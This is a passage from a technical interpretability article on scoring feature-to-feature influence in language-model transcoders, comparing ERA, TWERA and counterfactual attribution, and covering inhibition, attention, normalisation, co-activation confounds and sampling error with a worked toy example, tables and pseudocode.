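A large unused weight like B's could pass the outlier test, but it would fail the next step if T did not activate on the tokens that describe B. WeightLens therefore also relies on running the model to screen out interference, using a few chosen tokens where TWERA uses a dataset. The drawback is a narrower scope, since Golimblevskaia and colleagues designed the check for features that respond to a token regardless of context, and many features depend on context.

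## Inhibition, attention and other influences the averages leave out

B and E both score zero under ERA and TWERA. Zero is right for B, whose excitatory weight is never used, but it leaves out E's effect on T. E subtracts 6 from T's pre-activation on each of its 30 tokens. Suppose this leaves the pre-activation at −1. Without E it would be 5, and T would fire on 50 tokens instead of 20. No other source in the example changes T nearly as much.

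### When a source silences its target

Both scores fail completely once the inhibition is strong enough to keep the target inactive. The table varies only E's weight and holds T's threshold at zero.

| $V$ from E to T | T's activation on E's tokens | ERA | TWERA | E's actual effect on T, averaged over all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.5 | −0.045 | −1.02 | −0.045 |
| −1.0 | 2 | −0.090 | −1.64 | −0.090 |
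| −1.5 | 0.5 | −0.135 | −1.04 | −0.135 |
| −2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.150 |
| −3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.150 |

ERA is exact as long as T fires on E's tokens. Once T stops firing on them, ERA jumps from its most negative value to zero. TWERA starts to shrink toward zero earlier because it weights each token by T's remaining activation after inhibition.

The same weighting favours excitation over inhibition. If the rest of T's input comes to 5, a source that adds 3 raises T to 8, and a source that subtracts 3 lowers it to 2. TWERA then gives the first source's tokens four times the weight of the second's, although the two effects are equally large. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that TWERA, like attribution generally, handles inhibition badly, but they do not explain why. They also warn that any filter based on features occurring together will miss weights through which one feature consistently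 keeps another inactive.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model", the companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes a real case of inhibition. The model has a group of "can't answer" features that come on by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. When the user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the "can't answer" features are off or weaker than usual, and the model answers. For the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin, they stay on, and the model apologises. Artificially switching on the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport.

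An ERA list for a "can't answer" feature would include the sources that turn it on but could omit the ones that turn it off completely. Someone reading the list might conclude that the feature fires whenever a user asks a question, and miss the exception that lets the model answer. (The team found the suppression in attribution graphs, whose edges include paths through attention heads, so residual-direct weights may account for only part of it.)

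Attribution graphs have a similar gap because by default they show only active features. Ameisen and colleagues addressed this by pairing a prompt containing a known name with one containing an unknown name, and looking at features that were active on at least one of them. This works when a researcher already suspects what the model is suppressing, but it is less useful for finding unsuspected inhibition.

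### Counterfactual attribution

A more general remedy is to calculate how the target would change if the weight were absent. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* does this for the weights into its transcoder features. Write $h_j$ for the target's pre-activation and $g$ for its threshold function, either ReLU or JumpReLU. The counterfactual attribution on one token is

$$\Delta_{ij} = a_j - g\big(h_j - a_i V_{ij}\big).$$

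The second term is the activation the target would have without the source's contribution. On one of E's tokens, $a_T$ is 0 and $h_T$ is −1. Removing the source's contribution of −6 raises the pre-activation to 5, so $\Delta$ is $0 - 5 = -5$. The ordinary attribution is −6, but the last unit only lowers T's pre-activation from 0 to −1, which leaves its activation at 0. An effect of −5 on 30 of 1,000 tokens averages −0.15, whereas ERA gives 0.

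A and C keep their ERA values of 0.015 and 0.010, and B stays at zero. D falls from 0.015 to 0.010 because its tokens are near the threshold. The new score therefore still removes unused excitatory weights like B's. It also excludes inhibition that has no effect, since a negative weight counts only on tokens where the target would have been more active without it.

With JumpReLU, ordinary attribution can also be too low. Suppose T's threshold is 0.6 and its activation on a weak token is 1. Removing C's contribution of 0.5 leaves 0.5, which is below the threshold, so T's activation drops to 0. C's effect on that token is therefore 1, twice its attribution.

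Counterfactual effects do not add up across sources as ERA does. With the threshold back at zero, removing D from one of the weak tokens lowers T by 1 and removing C lowers it by 0.5, a total of 1.5 for a feature that fires at 1. The problem is more serious when either of two sources is enough to silence the target. If a second feature also subtracted 6 on E's tokens, T's pre-activation would be −7. Removing either source alone would raise it only to −1, so T would stay off and both sources would score zero. Several known-entity features that are each enough to silence a "can't answer" feature would disappear from the ranking for the same reason, so counterfactual attribution is only a partial remedy.

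Turner and colleagues describe one feature for which inhibition matters more than excitation. It fires strongly only on newline tokens, mostly in repeated declarations in computer code, yet the direct weight from the newline token to the feature is only weakly positive. The direct weights from various whitespace tokens are strongly negative. Attention heads give the feature about the same input on newlines as on those whitespace tokens, but the negative weights mean it needs more of that input to fire on whitespace. The feature therefore fires on newlines mainly because they don't inhibit it. The newline weight and the negative whitespace weights rank highest by effectiveness, an estimate of each weight's effect on the model's output that here uses counterfactual attributions.

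The drawback is that the score no longer factors into $V_{ij}$ times a statistic. Because the weight is now inside $g$, the researcher has to apply the threshold on each token before averaging, and has to process the text again if the weight changes.

The calculation also involves many more pairs. In the largest transcoder for 18L, about 88 of 10 million features are active on a token. ERA uses only pairs in which both features are active, or roughly 4,000 per token. An inhibited target is off, so computing the counterfactual score requires checking each active source against every later feature, or hundreds of millions of pairs. Turner and colleagues save work by skipping inactive sources, whose effect is always zero, but their transcoder has only 4,096 features. Their model also has a single layer, so none of its transcoder features feeds another. They applied the method to weights from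 tokens and positions to features, not to the feature-to-feature weights that ERA and TWERA were made for.

### Influence through attention heads

ERA and TWERA leave out everything that passes through attention heads, which means all influence between token positions and some of the influence within a position.

For a single head, the missing contribution has a simple form. Let the source fire at position $s$ and the target read at position $t$. From the expression that Dunefsky and colleagues derive for attention heads, the contribution through head $h$ is

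$$\alpha^h_{ts}\; a_i(s)\; V^h_{ij}, \qquad V^h_{ij} = e_j \cdot \big(W^h_{OV}\, d_i\big).$$

$W^h_{OV}$ is the head's output-value matrix, which determines how the head transforms the information it moves between positions. The attention weight $\alpha^h_{ts}$ is the share of attention that the head at position $t$ gives to position $s$, and it changes with the text.

One could still average this in the manner of ERA. The fixed part comes out of the expectation again:

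$$V^h_{ij}\; \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\mathbb{1}_j(t) \sum_{s \le t} \alpha^h_{ts}\, a_i(s)\Big].$$

The statistic is now the source's attention-weighted activation over the current and earlier positions, averaged as before with inactive targets counted as zero. Each pair of features has one score per head, and calculating it requires the attention patterns as well as the activations. Turner and colleagues use the same idea in their small model, replacing the tokens a head attends to with a single attention-weighted mixture.

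Adding the heads together is a problem because their fixed weights can have opposite signs. Suppose T's inputs from outside the residual-direct path add 2 on its strong tokens and subtract 1 on its weak ones, and all come from a feature G that fires at 4 on some earlier token. One head has a virtual weight of 1 from G to T and puts half its attention on G's position on the strong tokens, which contributes $0.5 \times 4 \times 1 = 2$. Another head has a virtual weight of −0.5 and puts half its attention on G's position on the weak tokens, which contributes $0.5 \times 4 \times (-0.5) = -1$.

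G then accounts for all of the difference between T's strong and weak firing. Its average contribution, summed over both heads, is only 0.5 per firing, less than A's 0.75, and would be zero if the second head's weight were −1. Scoring the heads separately gives 1.0 and −0.5, which makes the cancellation visible. ERA and TWERA lists for T would not include G.

Attention can also cancel a residual-direct connection that looks important. The largest positive direct weights into the newline feature come from positions in the text, which would suggest that the feature fires at particular places in a document. But information about position also reaches the feature through attention, and Turner and colleagues found that the two inputs almost offset each other, with a slope of −0.993 when one was regressed on the other. Together they never supplied more than about 30% of the input required for the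 feature to fire. An average of the direct path alone would have greatly overstated the influence of position.

Separate scores for each head are practical only when the source and target are close together. In a deeper model, a signal can pass through heads in several layers. With 16 heads per layer, a signal crossing five layers can go through any one head or bypass attention at each layer, which gives $17^5$, or about 1.4 million, possible routes. ERA covers only the route that bypasses attention at every layer.

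Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) avoid this growth in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that an edge between neighbouring layers passes through at most one head. They can then record how much each head contributes to the edge. The drawback, as usual with sparse autoencoders, is that edges through MLPs no longer split into an activation and a fixed weight.

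### Why a head attends where it does

Even a complete set of scores for every head would treat the attention patterns as fixed, but a feature can affect a target just by changing where a head attends. Ameisen and colleagues studied a prompt in which the model has to complete the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group". The word "National" has almost no influence in the attribution graph, and they suspect it acts mainly through the attention patterns, which the graph does not explain.

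Kamath and colleagues break down the attention score, the number that the head calculates for each pair of positions before the softmax turns the scores into shares of attention. The score is bilinear: it is linear in the residual stream at the reading position and also linear in the residual stream at the position the head might attend to. If each stream is a sum of features, leaving aside bias and error terms, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

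$$\text{score}(q,k) = \sum_m \sum_n a_m(q)\, a_n(k)\, \big(v_m^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_n\big).$$

Here $q$ is the reading position, $k$ is the candidate position, $v_m$ and $v_n$ are the features' vectors, and $W_{QK}$ is the head's fixed query-key matrix. Each term contains a fixed number, much like $V_{ij}$, but contributes only when two features are active at once, usually on different tokens. With rotary position embeddings, a common way of representing position, the query-key transformation also varies with the positions of the two tokens, so a pair of features no longer has a single number.

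Their first example is a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with the word "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The original attribution graph shows only that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". The new terms explain why by showing that the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. To check this, the team suppressed the features for names of aunts and uncles on the earlier "Sally" token, but only where they entered the attention scores of roughly 3 to 10% of the heads. The model then gave generic aunt names instead of "Sally".

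In another example, the same pair of features has opposite effects in different heads. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Interactions between "banana" and "yellow" features raise the attention scores of one group of heads, which feeds a feature for plausible properties, and lower those of a second group, which feeds a feature for discordant statements. Interactions between "banana" and "red" features do the reverse. Averaging the scores over all heads could make the two colours look irrelevant.

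These terms explain the scores but not the final pattern, because the positions share a fixed total of attention, so raising one score takes attention from every other position. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* shows algebraically that the change in the head's output is proportional to the difference between what the favoured position supplies and what the head was already supplying on average. More attention to a position that excites T can therefore lower T's input if the other positions excite it more. Kamath and colleagues can inspect this competition by hand, including negative terms at positions the head ignored, but they have no automatic way to find the inhibition that matters.

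This kind of influence has no single weight from one feature to another, because it depends on the feature at the reading position, the feature at the candidate position and what the head carries to the target.

### Paths through other features

ERA and TWERA measure only direct influence between features. If A excites a feature M and M excites T, then A influences T through M, but the score from A to T excludes that influence. Which influences count as direct depends partly on the transcoder. On a prompt asking for the country that goes with Copenhagen, Ameisen and colleagues found a chain of seven Copenhagen features when they used a separate transcoder for each layer. The cross-layer transcoder merged the chain into features in layer 1. ERA would count the merged features' output to a later target as direct, but with separate transcoders it would count only the last step of the chain.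 Merging can also hide real steps. In the same example, the separate transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer transcoder did not show.

Strong scores from feature A to feature M and from M to feature T don't guarantee that A influences T through M. Suppose M fires on 20 tokens. A excites M on ten of them, and M excites T only on the other ten. Both links have a positive ERA, although A never affects T through M. Averaging each link separately discards the information about whether they operate on the same tokens. To measure the indirect influence, one has to multiply the links on each token first and then average the products, as one could with complete attribution graphs.

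Chains of inhibition are even harder to capture. If A suppresses M, and M would otherwise have suppressed T, then T fires because of A, yet the links from A to M and from M to T both score zero.

### Normalisation

Layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. If the target's encoder reads the rescaled stream, the source's contribution on a token is not $a_i V_{ij}$ but

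$$\frac{a_i V_{ij}}{\sigma_j},$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the normalisation denominator at the target's layer on that token. The virtual weight omits it. (As Ameisen and colleagues write their formulas, the encoder reads the residual stream itself, in which case the denominators matter only on paths through attention heads.)

This omission is easier to repair than the others. The denominator depends on the token and the layer but not on the source, so a researcher can record $a_i/\sigma_j$ in place of $a_i$ and the average still factors. Without the repair, the inputs to one target can still be compared as long as the denominator varies little between tokens. Comparing one source's targets in different layers is riskier because the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer in many models, including 18L, where Ameisen and colleagues observed this growth. If the denominator is twice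 as large at one target's layer as at another's, equal virtual weights overstate the first target's input by a factor of two relative to the second's.

Methods for single prompts usually include the denominators by freezing them. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) holds attention patterns, normalisation factors and ReLUs at their values on the prompt, then calculates the derivative of the target's pre-activation with respect to the source's activation. The paper calls this derivative the virtual weight, so its virtual weights change with the prompt. Golimblevskaia and colleagues also treat these quantities as constants for a given input, and report that including the resulting derivatives makes attributions more reliable.

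Freezing still ignores any effect a feature has on the denominator. A feature that writes a very long vector makes the whole stream larger, so everything else in it counts for less after rescaling. Such a feature could weaken T's other inputs without having a negative weight to T. One hypothesis about why the stream grows is that later layers make room for new information this way, outweighing the old information instead of subtracting it.

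### Rare strong effects and frequent weak ones

The averages omit some information even when every contribution is residual-direct and correctly measured. For example, another target with the same firing pattern as T could have two new sources, H and K. H contributes 4 on one of the strong tokens, and K contributes 0.2 on each of the 20 tokens where the target fires. Each source contributes 4 in total, so both have an ERA of 0.004 and a conditional expected attribution of 0.2.

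Removing H switches the target off on one token, while removing K lowers the target slightly on every token but never switches it off. Counterfactual attribution also gives the two sources the same average, because the total drop in activation is 4 for both. TWERA separates them somewhat, with 0.32 for H and 0.2 for K, but only because the target happens to be strongly active on H's token.

Averaging the squared contribution would give H a score 20 times K's, because over twenty tokens where the target fires, H's single contribution squares to $4^2 = 16$ and K's twenty squared contributions sum to $20 \times 0.2^2 = 0.8$. This helps in a search for rare but decisive connections, but it would rank K far below H even though K contributes every time the target fires. A researcher who wants to find both kinds of connection can record how often the source is active when the target fires, and its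 average contribution when both are active. For H these values are 5% and 4, and for K they are 100% and 0.2.

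## How much of a ranking comes from co-activation rather than from the weight

Many extremely small weights have strong TWERA values, which Ameisen and colleagues count against their own measure. A correction that only removed interference would keep the remaining weights in their original order. TWERA also reorders them, and the team concludes that it relies heavily on co-activation.

TWERA can reorder weights as well as remove them. Compare it with a rule that keeps $V_{ij}$ unchanged if the source and target ever fire on the same token, and sets it to zero otherwise. In the running example, this rule sets B and E to zero and leaves A and D at 0.5 and C at 0.05, a tenth of D's weight. TWERA instead ranks C above D, at 0.5 against 0.3.

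But the deletion rule is too brittle to use. If B also fired at 3 on just one of T's weak tokens, the rule would restore B's full weight of 2.0 and rank it first, even though B's TWERA would be only 0.12. A correction has to depend partly on how often two features fire together, and the dispute is over how much.

### Which factor decides the order

Write $S_{ij}$ for the statistic that multiplies the weight, $\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]/\mathbb{E}[a_j]$. For any connection with a nonzero score,

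$$\log|\text{TWERA}_{ij}| = \log|V_{ij}| + \log S_{ij}.$$

Sorting by TWERA is the same as sorting by this sum. If one term varies much more than the other from pair to pair, that term mostly determines the order. In base-10 logarithms, D's weight is 1.0 higher than C's, but C's statistic is 1.22 higher than D's, so C ranks above D by 0.22.

The imbalance is probably larger in a real transcoder. If virtual weights followed a normal distribution, a weight in the top millionth by magnitude would be only about seven times the median. The co-activation statistic can vary far more. A source that fires at 3 whenever the target fires has a statistic of 3, while an unrelated source that fires at 3 on one token in 100,000 averages 0.00003. So a source with a top-millionth weight ranks below one with a median weight if it fires with the target less than a seventh as often, at equal strength. In the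 one-layer model of *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, one token's weights to the outputs are roughly normal, but their estimated effects span ten orders of magnitude.

The share of a ranking that comes from the weight depends on the scale chosen for the sources, because rescaling a source moves a constant from one logarithm to the other without changing their sum. C's weight is small partly because C fires at 10. If C fired at 1 and wrote ten times as much per unit, its weight would be 0.5, the same as D's, and the model's computation would be the same.

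One sensible choice is to measure each source in units of its mean activation when it fires. The weight then becomes the amount the source typically adds to the target, and the statistic becomes a frequency, still weighted by the target's activation.

| Source | $V$ to T | Typical contribution when the source fires | Weighted frequency | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
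| B | 2.0 | 6.0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| E | −2.0 | −6.0 | 0 | 0 |

D's advantage over C shrinks from tenfold to threefold, and C still ranks higher because its frequency is five times as high. Ameisen and colleagues compared raw weights, so their comparison doesn't show how many of the extremely small weights belong to sources that fire at large values.

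Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, use a similar split for features within a single sparse autoencoder. They multiply the overlap of two decoder vectors by $\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]$, then separate that average into how often the two features fire together and the average product of their activations when they do. Their decoder vectors have unit length, which fixes the units of the activations.

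They also found that geometry and co-activation are not independent. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-160M, a small language model, and measured the inner product of one feature's encoder with another's decoder, the nearest equivalent of a virtual weight. In the autoencoders whose encoders and decoders could differ freely, pairs with high co-activation had inner products close to zero. The likely reason is that with larger inner products, features that often fire together would distort each other's activations, and each would detect its own concept less accurately.

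Olah and colleagues report a related pattern in a toy network with two sets of features that never fire together. The weights between the sets varied more than the weights within them, and some were very large and negative. Both results suggest that large stray weights survive training mainly where they do no harm. If the same holds between transcoder layers, pairs that often fire together will tend to have small weights, and we should expect small weights with strong TWERA values. But neither result comes from transcoders, and a transcoder's target feature has to respond to at least some of the source features that fire with it.

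### Common causes

Two features can fire together because something else drives both. For example, a feature for chess and a later feature for board games might both read the word "chess" directly from the token's embedding. They would fire together on every mention of chess, but each would fire without the other.

The virtual weight between the chess and board-game features will rarely be exactly zero. If the chess feature fires at 10 whenever the board-game feature does, even a typical chance weight of 0.03 gives a TWERA of 0.3, the same as D's. This score correctly measures the chess feature's average contribution to the board-game feature, but it isn't evidence that the model learned to detect board games through the chess feature.

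The signs of strong scores on small weights give a rough check on whether those scores come mostly from common causes. If they do, about half should be negative, because a chance weight is as likely to be negative as positive. A clear majority of positive scores would suggest that many of the connections are not accidental.

*Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve, 2026) describes a real pair of features whose co-activation comes from the text. A feature labelled "yellow" often activates in the same sentences as a feature for national parks, because most of those sentences are about Yellowstone. The two features are in the same layer, so neither can activate the other.

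### Counting the weight twice

The opposite problem arises when a source does drive its target. Its contribution makes the target fire more strongly, which raises their co-activation, and TWERA then multiplies that co-activation by the weight again. On tokens where the target fires, write its activation as $a_j = V_{ij} a_i + r$, where $r$ is everything that does not come directly from the source. Then

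$$\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j] = V_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}[\mathbb{1}_j a_i^2] + \mathbb{E}[\mathbb{1}_j a_i r].$$

The first term is the co-activation that the source produces itself. After multiplication by $V_{ij}$ it contains the square of the weight.

| Source | $\mathbb{E}[a_i a_T]$ | Produced by the source itself | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.120 | 0.045 | 0.075 |
| C | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| D | 0.030 | 0.045 | −0.015 |

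More than a third of A's co-activation with T comes from A's input to T. D's share exceeds the total because the rest of T's input is negative on the tokens where D is active, so T would not fire there without D's input.

Doubling D's weight while holding everything else fixed raises T from 1 to 2.5 on those tokens and nearly quadruples D's TWERA, from 0.3 to 1.15. The same change to A raises its TWERA only from 1.2 to 2.54, because A's tokens already had 80% of the weighting. ERA doubles in both cases, since T fires on the same tokens as before.

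The weight counts twice in ERA only when it determines whether the target fires. If D's weight fell to 0.1, T would not fire on D's ten tokens, and the ERA would be 0 instead of 0.003.

The logarithmic split therefore cannot cleanly separate the model's contribution to a ranking from the text's, because part of $S_{ij}$ is an effect of $V_{ij}$, and the amount differs from source to source.

### Large input and informative input

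A good reply to the objection about small weights is that TWERA is an average contribution, so it can be large only if $V_{ij}a_i$ is large on tokens where the target fires. C supplies 0.5 of the 2.0 that T receives from features each time it fires. Dropping C because its weight is small would leave a quarter of that input unexplained. A small weight is also not necessarily a stray one. Olah and colleagues point to a feature for base64 text (data encoded as letters and digits) whose useful and stray weights overlap in size, and remark that the problem would be much easier if one could ignore small weights.

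But a feature can supply a lot of input to the target without being a good predictor of when it fires. C is active on half of all tokens. When C fires, the probability that T fires rises only from 2% to 4%, whereas T always fires when A or D does. In terms of mutual information, knowing whether A is active removes 43% of the uncertainty about whether T fires. The figure is the same for D and 14% for C.

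If C fired at 10 on every token, it would add 0.5 to T's pre-activation everywhere, exactly as a larger bias would. Its TWERA would still be 0.5, even though its activity would not help predict when T fires. Such a source belongs in an account of T's total input, but it can be left out of an explanation of why T fires on some tokens and not on others.

Ranking features only by how much information they carry about each other is no better, because two features with a common cause can predict each other perfectly without either affecting the other. The chess feature predicts the board-game feature very well but contributes little to it.

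### Subtracting the source's usual level

One possible repair is to give the source credit only for firing more than usual when the target fires, which means replacing $S_{ij}$ with its excess over the source's mean activation:

$$V_{ij}\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]} - \mathbb{E}[a_i]\right).$$

This is an illustration, not an established method. The bracket is the covariance part of TWERA, so a source that fires at a constant level scores zero, as intended.

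| Source | TWERA | Score from the excess |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 1.185 |
| B | 0 | −0.30 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.285 |
| E | 0 | +0.18 |

D moves narrowly ahead of C, because C is twice as active on T's tokens as in the text as a whole. The problems are that B's unused weight would come second in a list sorted by magnitude and that E's inhibitory weight would look excitatory.

The signs follow from what the new score measures, which is how T's tokens differ from ordinary text and no longer what each source supplies. The five values sum to 1.60, the difference between T's residual-direct input when T fires (2.0) and its average over all tokens (0.40). B usually adds 0.30 per token, and that input is missing when T fires. E usually subtracts 0.18, so its absence raises T's input. The score therefore partly captures E, which ERA and TWERA miss.

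Setting a negative bracket to zero would remove B and E again, but it would also remove any source that supplies real input while firing slightly less than usual. Dividing by $\mathbb{E}[a_i]$ instead of subtracting it would make the ranking depend on an arbitrary choice of units again, because the ratio doesn't change when the source is rescaled and so can't cancel the change in $V_{ij}$.

None of these formulas fits every purpose, but listing each source's overall firing rate beside its score would at least let a reader tell a dense source like C from a selective one like A.

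### Two graphs in place of one score

Winnicki and colleagues build separate graphs for co-activation and weight. They selected sparse autoencoder features relevant to a biology textbook from layers 20 and 21 of a Gemma language model, and recorded which features were present in each sentence.

The first graph uses only co-occurrence. It connects features in the same layer by their Jaccard index, which is the number of sentences that contain both features divided by the number that contain at least one. If we counted tokens instead of sentences, A and D would each score 0.5 with T, and C would score 0.04 because every token on which C fires alone increases the denominator.

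In the sentence-level graph, 87% of the total edge weight connects features that belong mainly to the same chapter. Much of the co-occurrence is therefore due to topic, a common cause of the kind described above. This percentage is probably higher than it would be for unselected features, because the filtering favoured features concentrated in particular parts of the book.

The other graph represents mechanism. It connects a layer-20 feature $i$ to a layer-21 feature $j$ through the units of a transcoder between them. If unit $k$ reads with vector $r_k$ and writes with vector $w_k$, the fixed strength of the connection is

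$$M_{ij} = \sum_k \max(d_i \cdot r_k,\, 0)\,\max(w_k \cdot e_j,\, 0).$$

This number comes from trained vectors alone, much like a virtual weight. For a particular sentence, the researchers then count each unit's product only on tokens where both features are active, and scale it by the unit's activation. ERA also requires the target to be active. Both versions keep only positive products, so they omit inhibition.

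When Winnicki and colleagues label a connection in words, they also look at sentences in which only one of the two features is active. In the running example, this would expose C immediately, since C fires without T on 480 tokens and A never fires without T.

They consider the mechanism graph stronger evidence than correlation between features, but concede that it doesn't establish a unique causal structure. They did not test whether its connections predict the effects of interventions better than those of the co-occurrence graph.

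### A comparison by intervention

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, ran a test of this sort on an image generator, FLUX.1[schnell]. The model tends to give objects their usual colours, so it often draws a red stop sign when asked for a white one. The team had found a feature for red image regions and wanted to know which other features to suppress along with it.

They always used four features, the red feature and three companions from the layers that process the prompt, and varied only how they chose the companions. One set came from an attribution graph. Another was the three features that co-activated most with the red feature over 48 prompts. For each method they generated 240 images, using 30 random seeds for each of eight prompts, and an annotator judged the images without knowing which method had produced them.

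| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| With companions most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| With companions chosen by co-activation | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| With companions from the attribution graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

Co-activation alone accounted for most of the effect. The graph's companions produced the requested colour 5.4 percentage points more often, but this difference was not statistically significant. They also destroyed the object less often, and this difference may be larger than the totals indicate, because they destroyed it in all 30 images of a blue strawberry but in only about three of the other 210.

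A plausible explanation is that stop-sign features fire together with the red feature whether or not they cause it to fire, so co-activation also selects features needed to draw the sign. The connection strengths would help screen these out. On two other image generators, with a vision-language model as the judge, the graph's companions corrected the colour more often and destroyed the object less often. On FLUX.1[dev], they corrected the colour in 81.9% of cases, compared with 62.7% for co-activation, and destroyed the object in 7.2%, compared with 31.3%.

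The experiment doesn't test TWERA, because Mazur and colleagues used attributions from single prompts, and the paths from prompt to image run through attention, which TWERA leaves out. They also picked the graph's companions by judgement, choosing sources associated with red objects, while a fixed rule chose the co-activation set. Some of the graph's advantage may therefore come from their judgement.

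## Estimating the weights from a sample of text

The virtual weight $V_{ij}$ has no sampling error, because anyone can calculate it exactly from the trained vectors. All the sampling error in ERA and TWERA comes from the co-activation statistic, which probably affects the ranking more than the weight does. A ranking's reliability therefore depends on how much text the sample contains.

### The procedure

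1. Run the original model over the text and apply the transcoder's encoders to get the feature activations on each token. The replacement model would be a poor substitute because its errors can compound from layer to layer.
2. On each token where target $j$ fires, add $a_i$ to one running total and $a_i a_j$ to another, for every active source $i$ in an earlier layer.
3. Also keep a total of $a_j$ and a count of the tokens on which the target fires.
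4. After the last token, divide the totals.
5. Multiply by $V_{ij}$.

For one target $j$:

```
N = 0; m = 0; total_j = 0
for each token in the text:
    N += 1
    if a[j] > 0:
        m += 1
        total_j += a[j]
        for each active feature i in an earlier layer than j:
            n[i] += 1
            s[i] += a[i]
            p[i] += a[i] * a[j]

for each i with n[i] > 0:
    ERA[i]         = V(i, j) * s[i] / N
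    conditional[i] = V(i, j) * s[i] / m
    TWERA[i]       = V(i, j) * p[i] / total_j
```

For source A and target T in the running example, `s` ends at 30, `p` at 120 and T's own total at 50. These values reproduce A's ERA of 0.015 and TWERA of 1.2. The count `n` is needed to judge the error, although neither formula uses it.

The version for all pairs loops over the active features twice:

```
for each token in the text:
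    N += 1
    for each active feature j:
        m[j] += 1
        total[j] += a[j]
        for each active feature i in an earlier layer than j:
            n[i, j] += 1
            s[i, j] += a[i]
            p[i, j] += a[i] * a[j]
```

The division and multiplication at the end are the same.

### What it costs

The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for 18L has 10 million features, which make $10^{14}$ ordered pairs. Storing a four-byte number for each pair would take 400 terabytes, or about half that if the table includes only pairs whose target is in a later layer. But the 88 features active on an average token form only 3,828 unordered pairs. (The average number of pairs is somewhat higher, since tokens with many active features contribute disproportionately.) Each token changes the totals only for pairs in which both features are active, so a program needs to store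 only the pairs that have been active together at least once.

The table can still get large. A sample of 150 million tokens produces about 574 billion updates. If every update belonged to a new pair and each entry took 20 bytes, the table would reach about 11.5 terabytes. The actual table would be smaller because many pairs recur.

The table for a single target is much easier to store. The average feature in this transcoder fires about 1,300 times in 150 million tokens, with around 87 other features each time, so its table has at most about 115,000 entries and fits in a few megabytes. The model has to process the same text however many targets are tracked, so it makes sense to collect the totals for every target of interest at once.

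*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a similar calculation for its effectiveness scores. Turner and colleagues made one pass over $2^{29}$ tokens (about 537 million), more than five times the amount used to train the model. For scores that factor into a weight and a statistic, they kept a running sum for each pair and multiplied by the weight once at the end. The same pass collected the sums for all the variants of the score they wanted to compare. The calculation needs no backward passes, and separate machines can process different batches of text because their sums can be added together.

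Turner and colleagues don't describe this procedure for ERA or TWERA by name, but both quantities factor in the same way. They also had less to store. One four-byte number for each of their 331 million virtual weights takes 1.3 gigabytes, so a full table is practical.

### Sampling error

Suppose source and target fire together on $n$ tokens of the sample. If tokens were independent draws and the pair is rare, the relative standard error of ERA is about

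$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + c^2}{n}},$$

where $c$ is the standard deviation of the source's activation over those $n$ tokens, divided by its mean. The error is therefore at least roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$, and higher if the source's strength varies. Ten shared tokens give an error of at least 32%, and getting below 10% takes at least a hundred.

The conditional expected attribution and TWERA can do better, because they divide by a total that also depends on how often T happened to fire in the sample. Part of the error cancels. For TWERA the standard error of the statistic $S_{ij}$ (the factor that multiplies the weight) is approximately

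$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_t a_j(t)^2\,\big(a_i(t) - S_{ij}\big)^2}}{\sum_t a_j(t)}.$$

Replacing $a_j$ with the indicator $\mathbb{1}_j$, and $S_{ij}$ with the plain mean, gives the error for the conditional measure. The relative errors in the running example are:

| Source | Tokens shared with T | ERA | ERA ÷ firing rate of T | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 32% | 22% | 9% |
| C | 20 | 22% | 0% | 0% |
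| D | 10 | 32% | 22% | 36% |

C's zeros understate the error. C fired at exactly 10 on all 20 of T's tokens, so the sample contains no variation from which to estimate an error. A source that was silent on 14% of T's tokens overall would still have a 5% chance of firing on all 20 in a sample. A's 9% is probably too low for a similar reason, since it depends on A having fired on all ten strong tokens.

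The cancellation helps little if the source fires on only a small share of the target's tokens. The errors of both measures are then at least $1/\sqrt{n}$ again.

Target weighting usually costs some precision because a few strong tokens carry most of the weight. A standard measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

$$\frac{\big(\sum_t a_j(t)\big)^2}{\sum_t a_j(t)^2}.$$

For T this is $50^2/170$, or about 14.7, so 20 active tokens count as fewer than 15. The formula assumes that the source's activation is unrelated to how strongly the target fires. This would be true of a source that fired at 3 on half of T's strong tokens and half of its weak ones, and its error would rise from 22% under the conditional measure to 26% under TWERA. It isn't true of A or D. A's estimate is more stable because A fires on all the tokens that carry most of the weight, while D's is less stable because it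 depends on tokens that carry only 20% of the weight.

The effective sample is likely to shrink more for real features than for T. Golimblevskaia and colleagues note that feature activations are typically highly skewed toward zero. If a target's nonzero activations followed an exponential distribution, the effective sample would be half the number of active tokens, and a heavier tail would reduce it further.

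### Tokens from the same document

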